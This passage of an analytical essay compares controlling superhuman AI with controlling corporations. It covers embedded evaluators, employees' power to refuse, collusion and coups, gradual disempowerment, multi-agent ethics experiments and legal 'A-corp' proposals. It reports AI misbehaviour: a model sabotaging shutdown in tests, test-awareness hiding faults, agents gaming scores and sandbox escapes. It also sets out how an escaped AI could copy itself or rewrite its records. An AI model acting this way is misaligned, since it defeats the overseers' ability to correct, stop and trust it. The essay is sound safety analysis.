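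Apollo's other terms are stricter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the sealed firm admitted evaluators on these terms and a worker told them about the solvents, the evaluators could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or they found the waste pipe themselves.

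Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, and that OpenAI must approve the staff taking part but does not pay them. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

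OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Von Arx's complaint is serious because employees exposed more of the cases in the fraud study than any other single source, and they can tell evaluators where to look.

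SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and SE Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. SE Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR later disagreed publicly about the threshold, which suggests that it is more independent than this criticism implied, but Anthropic can still revoke any authority METR has.

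Bank examiners have much firmer legal powers than METR. They can demand records and order a bank to change what it does, although the law generally keeps their findings secret, so METR can tell the public more. Even with these powers, examiners can fail to get problems fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. At the time, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

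## What human members and equal rivals contribute

Employees can expose a company's misconduct or refuse to carry it out. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed footage from American military drones. About a dozen people resigned, and Google announced it would not renew the contract. No court or regulator had intervened, but Google needed its engineers and would have struggled to replace them.

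This suggests a fourth view of control, that corporations may be controllable because of their members and surroundings, regardless of how they think. Their members are people, who have bodies, families and consciences and can go to prison. They are surrounded by other firms, governments and trading partners of similar ability. A superhuman AI that lacked both restraints could be harder to control than a corporation, even if it thought exactly as a corporation does.

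### People who can refuse

Arbital accepts that some companies, such as the tobacco firms, have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world. But even a tobacco company consists of humans, who would probably balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips. The example refers to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would use up everything, including people, to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital concedes that a board of directors could conceivably manoeuvre itself into approving such a plan, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders at once.

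Personal interests also restrain companies in less extreme cases. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years for his part in the emissions fraud. Volkswagen could pay fines, but it could not serve his sentence for him. Arbital points out that the people who take the risks may not get the rewards. If employees murdered a rival's chief executive, much of the benefit would go to shareholders, while the employees would face the murder charge.

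This restraint protects a company's members much better than it protects the public. For example, the East India Company's officials did not starve in the Bengal famine. The restraint also fails when harm is spread thinly. Suppose a plan earns a manager a bonus of $1 million and does $10 billion of damage, shared equally among eight billion people. The manager's own share is $1.25. Self-interest stops a plan only if the plan would badly hurt people whose help the company needs and they realise this in time. Human extinction would kill all of them, so the restraint is strongest against the outcome that people fear most from AI.

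Any AI that runs without staff lacks human members, however intelligent it is. But a superhuman AI might still depend on people outside it, such as those who run power stations and make computer chips, and they could refuse to help. It would escape that dependence only if machines did all this work, or if it could reliably pay or deceive the people who did.

It is less clear that an AI must also lack a conscience. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, an essay about automated companies, warns that they would have "no ethical qualms we didn't program into them". Developers might manage to program some in. But an AI system does not need air or food, so it has no bodily reason to object to a plan that would make the planet uninhabitable. Nearly all employees have that reason, even those with no conscience.

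### Rivals of similar strength

Corporations also operate in what Arbital calls a strongly multipolar world, where many parties hold power. Any company faces others its own size, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners it needs. All of them consist of people who think as fast as its own staff and at least as well. If one of ten equally powerful companies attacked the rest, it would face nine times its own strength. To win, it would have to grow more than ninefold or recruit five allies.

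A superhuman AI would lack equal rivals only in some scenarios. Arbital describes one in which the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next. If that project's AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as people, it can do about 167 years' worth of thinking in those two months. It might use that time to improve itself, design new organisms or learn to manipulate people, and so overcome an initial lack of money and equipment. Companies usually keep their bargains partly because a partner they cheat can retaliate, but an AI that could destroy its partners would not have to worry about that.

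Besides a fast thinker, this scenario requires that much of the work be thinking rather than waiting for experiments, and that the AI's rivals be unable to use the same two months equally well. Arbital's example of a decisive discovery is solving protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of proteins' shapes in 2020, and nobody gained power over everyone else, though predicting a shape is much easier than building an organism.

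Equal rivals don't necessarily protect bystanders. The English and French East India companies were fairly well matched in the 1740s, and they fought each other across southern India, greatly harming the people who lived there. Rival AI systems would help people only if some of them had reasons to side with people, or if people could play them off against one another.

### Coups and collusion

Equal rivals also provide little protection if they join forces. The reader who raised the single-soldier example with Jenner and Treutlein thought their disagreement depended on whether AI systems would collude by default. Modern weapons make a soldier far more dangerous than a civilian, and the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, but no soldier today can seize even a small city alone. Soldiers who want to take over a state need many others to join them, and people who plan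 to break their oaths have good reason to distrust one another. Most soldiers also want to serve their country.

The Inca example supports the reader's point more than it might seem to, because the Spaniards also depended on persuading others to join them. They arrived just after a civil war and later fought alongside thousands of local allies.

A simple model shows why trust matters so much. Suppose an officer gains *G* if a coup succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, and would get nothing by staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

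*L* / (*G* + *L*).

If failure means execution, and an officer considers that nine times as bad as success is good, joining a coup is worthwhile for him only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of success. But that chance depends on how many others join, and they are making the same calculation about him. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half failed, and presumably many other coups were never attempted.

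Copies of one AI system might find this much easier. Each could predict the others' choices from its own, and the same similarity can help them keep a secret better than employees can. If they all wanted the same thing, they wouldn't fight over how to divide the gains. The reader agreed that AI systems, especially copies, have a lot in common that humans don't, but thought secret coordination would still be hard. He also noticed that making AI systems more cooperative might make them safer, or might make them more dangerous by helping them cooperate with one another against people.

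The analogy also assumes that weapons need soldiers to operate them. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that could replace those people would remove this limit on a ruler's power. A general with an obedient robot army would not have to win over any other officers. The danger in that case comes from the AI systems' obedience to the general, so it doesn't depend on them colluding.

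Jenner and Treutlein accepted that their post had not dealt with the reader's argument well. They thought collusion would become fairly likely at some point, but they gave two reasons to worry even without it. One was that if AI systems improved very quickly, they would have little reason to keep working within human institutions. The reader agreed, but doubted that such a leap would take less than about six months. He still worried that even several years of gradual progress might not give society enough time to adapt.

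Their other reason was that people might own the whole economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they want, without AI systems breaking any laws in ways that anyone noticed. The reader replied that large companies and states already trick and exploit people, yet people are much better off than in the Stone Age, when they had more direct control over their lives. Jenner and Treutlein answered that this could change, because pursuing an approximate goal, such as sales, may improve people's lives up to a point and make them worse beyond it. For example, some AI systems might become superhumanly persuasive advertisers while others protected customers from advertisements and wrote honest reviews, and nobody knows whether the two effects would balance.

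### Replacing the staff one at a time

A Slate Star Codex post describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Software and robots then replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, and finally an automated investment fund replaces the shareholders. Each change makes the company more profitable, but by the end profit is its only remaining goal.

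A stricter version of this thought experiment keeps the human owners, the charter and all the legal duties, and replaces only the staff with AI systems. Each system does its job exactly as well and as fast as the person it replaces, so the company never becomes more intelligent. The table shows what disappears as the staff are replaced.

| Who leaves | What goes with them |
|---|---|
| Factory and warehouse workers | The power to strike, and people who would refuse to handle something dangerous to themselves |
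| Engineers and safety staff | People who would lose a professional licence or reputation by approving a bad design |
| Accountants and lawyers | People who risk their own careers when they sign a false statement |
| Managers | People who could decline to pass on an order |
| Chief executive | The person whom a court would be most likely to imprison |
| Directors | The last people inside the company with legal duties of their own |

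If the law stays the same, companies may never replace their last human members, the directors, with AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. Courts can hold human directors to account, but a human board restrains the company only if the directors know what the AI staff are doing.

The external restraint remains after all six replacements, because competitors can still undercut the company, regulators can still fine it, and customers can still leave. It weakens only if the AI staff become much faster or more capable than the people outside. If every other company replaces its staff too, the rivals remain equal to one another, but human customers and officials may no longer be able to match any of them.

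The internal restraint disappears gradually. Suppose managers want to sell batteries that they know can catch fire, and the plan needs 20 people in different roles. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, they decide independently, and one refusal stops the plan. The chance that it goes ahead is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The next table shows how this chance rises as AI systems that always obey take over these roles.

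| People left in the 20 roles | Chance that the plan goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 per cent |
| 15 | 21 per cent |
| 10 | 35 per cent |
| 5 | 59 per cent |
| 1 | 90 per cent |
| 0 | 100 per cent |

The first replacement adds only about one percentage point to the danger, and the last adds ten, so a company that checked after each early replacement would see almost no difference. However, the calculation overstates how much human staff reduce the danger, because a real company can often find someone else to do what one employee refuses to do.

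It also assumes that AI staff always obey, but developers could build AI staff that sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested on the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI staff could follow the law and company rules, not just the chief executive's commands, and report suspicious activity to powerful human stakeholders. Well-trained AI staff might even refuse improper orders more reliably than people, as the paint company's copies might be more likely to report illegal dumping. But whoever trains or instructs the AI staff could also make them all stop objecting at once, which nobody can do to 20 people.

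Experiments on delegation suggest that obedience is a real concern. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. According to a summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), they did this by setting a broad goal or supplying training examples. Machine agents were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Replacing an employee with an AI system may therefore remove someone who would refuse an unethical instruction and make the manager more willing to give one.

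### Companies made of AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents fill every role in an organization. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

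Ten tasks required a business proposal, each based on a US federal agency's action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to earn more from loans. The lender Countrywide Financial had paid $335 million over pursuing that goal by steering minority borrowers into more expensive loans. The other two tasks required software. One program had to recommend news articles in a setting where misinformation attracted more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

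In the consultancy teams, agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. Another AI model graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues ran each business task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

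With Claude Opus 4.1, teams generally did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. On the loan task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues write in a blog post about the study that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and it planned to minimise scrutiny by regulators.

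Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But about 78 per cent of the ethics gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Crowdworkers who were not ethics experts also rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which system had written each one. Their ethics scores averaged 0.38 for the teams' proposals and 0.72 for the single agents'.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second agent, whose own program was more balanced, approved it.

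Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancy teams of different sizes and structures. Structure made little difference, but teams with more agents told to ignore ethics scored lower on ethics. The choice of model mattered far more. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics with two versions of Claude.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
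| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini was bad at following the instructions for sending emails. All these models date from 2025, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in today's systems.

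The experiment had no human companies for comparison, and real companies with human staff had faced enforcement action over conduct like that in the ten business tasks. The experiment therefore can't show that a company of AI agents behaves worse than an ordinary one, but it does show that having objectors inside an organisation is not enough to prevent such conduct. Google's engineers could resign, talk to journalists and take their skills elsewhere, while an agent that the others stopped emailing could not stop the proposal.

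Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes another experiment, which found a problem with records rather than ethics. A simulated organisation's shared account of events gradually became false, although each agent behaved reasonably from its own point of view. This did not happen when a single agent worked through the same scenario. The author guesses that agents stuck to their own accounts and that later agents would not go beyond their job descriptions to correct them. He suggests giving one agent the job of keeping the records accurate. Human bureaucracies have the same fault, but an auditor or a journalist can question the clerk who noticed the error.

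### Gradual disempowerment

The battery company's staff restrained it because it needed them. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied the same reasoning to whole societies in a paper called "Gradual Disempowerment". They argued that people could permanently lose influence over the future without any sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

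1. Governments and companies depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. This gives them reasons to keep people healthy and reasonably content, in addition to the pressure from voters and customers.
2. AI systems become cheaper and better at this work. Organisations that keep using people lose to those that don't.
3. Institutions then need people less, so people have less to bargain with, even if their formal rights stay the same.
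4. The losses reinforce one another. For instance, companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on weakening the laws that protect workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces this process through the economy, culture and the state. It describes AI taking over jobs and economic decisions, producing most of what people read and watch, and running an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no real part.

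Countries that rely on oil income provide a rough test of the claim about states, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia does not tax salaries and has no elected national parliament. Norway has also earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes can still serve them, at least if good institutions come first. Both countries still need human soldiers and officials, however, so this test is much milder than the one the paper describes.

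*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of companies, land and machines. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. The owners would also decide what culture was worth producing, because they would pay for it. Most people might lose their influence, but a few rich or powerful ones would keep theirs. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that people would have time to respond, because the process is gradual.

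This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less comforting to the great majority who own little. It also assumes that ownership gives control, which Jenner and Treutlein doubted. The owners of the battery company can vote to replace its AI chief executive, but they would probably choose the replacement on the advice of another AI system. If that advice is honest and good, they are still in charge. The essay says that its case is much weaker if alignment fails, and describes a future in which most people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger.

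One possible remedy is to give each person an AI representative loyal to them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that individuals are not the only agents in the world. For illustration, it supposes that individuals have 60 per cent of the world's agency, and corporations and states 20 per cent each. Suppose AI then doubles what individuals can do but quadruples what corporations and states can do, because they can afford more of it. The individuals' share falls to 43 per cent (120 out of 280), even though each person can do twice as much. Representatives would still help, since without them the share would fall to 27 per cent.

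Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people almost as spectators. New machines have provoked organised resistance before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička expects conflict to begin before AI reaches its full abilities, because people react to what they think is coming. He also thinks Europe, China and the United States are likely to take different paths, so disempowerment would not necessarily be global.

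The objection makes it less likely that people will lose power without resisting, but resistance does not always succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. American screenwriters did better in 2023, winning limits on how studios could use AI after a strike of almost five months. The studios needed scripts, much as Google needed engineers. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on an employer, so strikes can only help workers before AI replaces them. Protests and elections could still work afterwards, as long as the soldiers and officials who would have to suppress them are people who might refuse.

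## Means of control that exist for AI and not for corporations

Replacing a company's staff with AI systems removes people who might refuse an order, but it also gives the company powers no employer has over people. Whoever runs an AI system can copy it, rewrite it, restore an earlier version or stop it mid-task. According to Premise 4, such powers would not make up for the controls that a superhuman AI escapes. LeCun expects the opposite, because engineers can change an AI's objectives directly.

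### The case that AI is easier to control

People can influence someone's behaviour by changing what that person sees and hears, shaping how the person learns, or acting directly on the person's brain. Optimists about AI control argue that all three work far better on AI than on people.

A developer can choose everything that an AI system reads, and can try a thousand wordings of an instruction on fresh copies that don't remember the other attempts. An employer can offer an employee a rise, argue with her or threaten to dismiss her, but she also talks to friends, reads the news and will remember if the employer lies. A developer also chooses all the training data and which answers to reward, whereas parents and teachers choose only a small part of what a child learns from. Researchers routinely change the numbers inside a model, but people have few ways to act directly on someone's brain,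 and one of them, getting the person drunk, is imprecise.

A person can also refuse such treatment, hire a lawyer and sue. Corporations have many of the same protections and can lobby for better ones. An AI system has no legal rights, so its developer can retrain or delete it without anyone's consent.

Research on controlling AI is cheaper too. Researchers can restore the model to its original state after each experiment, so nothing it learned affects the next one. A method that works can also be applied to more copies at almost no cost. Nobody would pay $50 million for a way to control one employee perfectly, but divided among a million copies of an AI system, that comes to $50 each.

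Users sometimes talk a model into breaking its developer's rules (jailbreaking). Whether a model is controllable depends on who is trying to control it, and a developer whose model obeys a fraudster has lost control of it in the sense that matters. Optimists reply that the model is still under someone else's control, which is a fair point about how easily people can steer models.

### What the same measures cost a corporation

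The optimists compare AI with individual people. Corporations act through people, so most of the difficulty of controlling people also applies to corporations, but a government can do some things to a company that it cannot do to a person, such as selling it in pieces. The table therefore compares each measure for AI with its nearest corporate equivalent.

| Measure | What a developer can do | Nearest equivalent for a corporation | What it costs there |
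|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward the behaviour it wants across huge numbers of examples | New bonuses, rules and courses for staff | Often years of effort, and old habits may survive |
| Editing | Change the numbers inside the model that produce a behaviour | Replace managers or reorganise departments | Severance pay and lost knowledge, with no direct effect on how anyone thinks |
| Copying | Change one copy and compare it with the original | Try a new rule at one branch | Branches differ, and staff know about the trial |
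| Resetting | Go back to a saved version | Undo a merger or rehire former managers | Legal fees and disruption, and nobody forgets what happened |
| Pausing | Stop the system and resume from the same point | Suspend the company's business | Wages, rent and interest fall due while customers leave |
| Withholding access | Deny it tools, data, money or computers | Withdraw a licence or ban others from supplying it | Staff, suppliers and customers suffer too |

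The American bank Wells Fargo shows how slowly a corporation can learn. Its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. The bank dropped the targets in 2016, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade it to grow until it improved its management. The limit stayed in place until June 2025.

Researchers can edit the activity inside an AI model, and corporations have no real counterpart to this. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. A bank cannot make a sales manager more honest by directly changing the activity in their brain. But researchers can find and interpret only some of the patterns in a model, so editing remains a rough tool.

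A developer can reset an AI quickly by restoring an earlier version. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that had learned to win approval by flattering users, even encouraging them to pursue dangerous ideas. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. By contrast, AOL and Time Warner completed a disastrous merger in January 2001 and did not separate until December 2009. But restoring the old ChatGPT did not undo anything that users had already done on the flattering version's advice.

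A paused AI system cannot respond to the pause unless a copy is running somewhere else, whereas a closed company's directors and lawyers can challenge the closure in court the same afternoon. The company must also keep paying its employees, which comes to $3 million a day if it has 10,000 who each cost $300 a day.

Withholding access is the measure that works best on corporations. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its business within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its leadership. This kind of control therefore exists for both corporations and AI, but a developer can restrict an AI's access much more finely, for instance by letting it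 read a customer's file but not change it.

### What training leaves open

A developer who chooses every reward still does not choose what the model ends up pursuing. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The owner wants the puppy to stop urinating anywhere in the house, but it may learn only to avoid the living room. A model likewise has to generalise from examples. Once it is in use, its goals also depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and its own stored notes. These may be vague or conflict with one another.

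Suppose a model will meet 20 kinds of situation and can act well or badly in each. Training teaches it to act well in 15 of them. It could still act in any of 2⁵ = 32 ways across the other five, only one of which is good in all five.

The 32 ways are not equally likely, because training favours simple rules. Optimists argue that this makes a secretly disloyal model improbable. Such a model would have to keep working out how to please its trainers in order to protect a different goal, and a model whose goal is the task itself needs fewer steps. This is a reasonable argument against elaborate plots, but it does not rule out simple rules such as "tell users what they like to hear", which is roughly what ChatGPT learned.

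Models can also acquire aims that nobody wanted, because those aims help with almost any task. Avoiding shutdown is one such aim, since a system that is switched off cannot finish its work. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments, though OpenAI had not intended this behavior. The model resisted shutdown less often when the researchers reworded their instructions.

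Training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of ordinary situations, recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then see it misbehave in

*r* × (1 − *a*)

of their tests. If *r* is 20 per cent and the model never recognises a test, they see the full 20 per cent. If it learns to recognise three tests in four, they see 5 per cent, although it is no safer than before. A company can also behave for inspectors, but its managers have to arrange that deliberately and keep it quiet.

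### Results from 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct other models. It covered ten faults that tests can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training. The agents could see one another's results and worked until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

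Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score *b* and a perfect score of 1 each method closed. If the new score is *s*, that share is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Raising a model's honesty from 60 to 80 per cent of cases closes half the gap to complete honesty. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one of them. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

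The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. The comparison favours the agents because they made about 150 attempts at each fault, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, which supports the claim that research on controlling AI is cheap.

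One smaller experiment bears more directly on superhuman AI, because the system doing the training was weaker than the one it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were very close in ability, so the result provides little evidence about whether people could correct a system far more capable than themselves.

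Chen and colleagues list other limits. The agents can work only on faults that somebody knows how to measure, which rules out new faults and makes rare ones difficult. Nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Faults that appear only after days of independent work would take much longer to test, so developers might improve models' capabilities faster than their safety. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

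Larger models have improved as well. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined than before to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But Mythos 5.2 also seems more aware of tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

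By the start of September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". According to its *System Card* (2026), the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### When the measures might stop working

People use computers to carry out every measure in the table, so an AI system that gained control of the right computers could carry them out too. It could copy itself elsewhere, restore a version that its developer had deleted or change its own goals, whereas a prisoner cannot operate on his own brain. Software also usually has many overlooked faults, while a concrete cell has few weak points. An AI that found a fault in the software might be able to rewrite the record of what it had done.

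Optimists answer that employees are not confined at all, so even imperfect confinement gives a developer more control over an AI system than an employer has over its staff. That is true while the confinement lasts, but an escaped AI system could soon be running in a thousand places, whereas a dishonest employee who leaves is still one person, whom the police can look for.

How easily a superhuman AI could move to other computers depends on how much computing power it needs. If it needs 10,000 specialised chips working closely together, few places could run it. A million home computers might have as much power in total, but they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from one another. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so capable minds don't always need that much hardware. Withholding computers would become much harder if developers found a way to run a superhuman system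 on a few of them.

Optimists also pointed out in 2023 that each of OpenAI's assistants had been easier to control than the one before. Their critics replied that the trend would reverse only when a system could reverse it, and none of those assistants was close to being able to. Success with weak systems therefore does little to settle the dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up.

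People may also stop using a measure that still works. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Switching off an AI system that ran hospitals and power grids could be much worse. Suppose that doing so would cost *C*, and that leaving the system on carries a probability *p* of harm *H*. Operators who weigh only these costs will switch it off if

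*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the cost of stopping the system, *C*, is $1 billion, and its operators see a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, which is less than *C*, so they will leave the system running. As society relies on the system more, *C* rises and they need stronger evidence of danger before they stop it. They could keep *C* down by maintaining a simpler backup, but a backup costs money every year and may never be needed.

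### Giving AI the form of a corporation

Whoever runs the AI system can use the measures in the table, but courts and people the system has harmed cannot use them directly. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose giving AI agents a version of the corporate form, so that the law can reach them as it reaches companies.

They start from the premise that the law cannot deter an agent it cannot identify. Suppose one of two identical twins commits crimes and the courts always punish the other. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, the punishment gives her no reason to stop. AI agents are even harder to tell apart, since they can split into copies, work in groups with other companies' models and disappear when a task is done.

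The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own it, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. One AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would treat everything signed with that key as the A-corp's own act, whichever AI was responsible. The manager could also give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry would list every A-corp and its human owners. Arbel and colleagues think governments should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to check their credentials as banks check customers' identities.

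The threat of losing assets would be the main control on A-corps. An AI agent needs money and computing power, whatever its goal. When a court awards damages against an A-corp, its managers have less of both. If the state dissolves it, they have none left to run on. An AI that cared nothing for the law would still have a reason to obey it. It would also have a reason to keep the A-corp's key away from AI systems with other aims, because they might spend the assets or commit crimes that the A-corp would have to pay for. A-corps that trusted the wrong systems would go broke, and most of the survivors would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

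This has the same weakness as fining a company with few assets. If an A-corp owns $50,000 and can advance its goal by stealing $5 million and spending it before anyone notices, the threat of losing everything afterwards would do little to deter it. Its owners would normally have limited liability, as a company's shareholders do.

Arbel and colleagues concede that deceptive AI systems might present false credentials, and that voluntary checks would achieve little against them without legal penalties and ways of detecting fraud. They also acknowledge the worry that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel, and that an A-corp could help it get there by giving it resources. They reply that courts could at least see and confiscate those resources, that an AI able to prosper lawfully would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would defend a system they profit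 from. They do not claim that A-corps would solve the whole problem. Their third reply assumes that the other A-corps would not join the rebellion, which is less certain if copies of one model run many of them.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, quoted in *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018), was much more pessimistic about companies run by algorithms. LoPucki argued that such companies would be hard to deter because they have no human controller to imprison. They could also set up copies of themselves abroad, in some places within an hour and for as little as $70. If a company had copies in three countries, dissolving one would not affect the other two. Yampolskiy added that a company could create a second company that would commit a crime and then cease to exist.

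The A-corp proposal would solve part of this problem. Registered owners would be easier to trace, and a new copy would have no money or computing power unless the original gave it some of its own. But a copy could still run in a country that did not require registration. Arbel and colleagues hope that large markets would set the standard for everyone else, and they accept that international agreement would be slow.

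### Reaching AI through its developer

For now, governments control AI mainly by controlling the companies that develop it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

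The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that access began to return the next day.

This was extremely fast by the standards of corporate regulation, and Anthropic could restore the models afterwards, whereas nobody could restore Arthur Andersen. But the case was easy because few people could have come to depend on models only days old, and because Anthropic had not published their weights, so no one else could lawfully keep them running.

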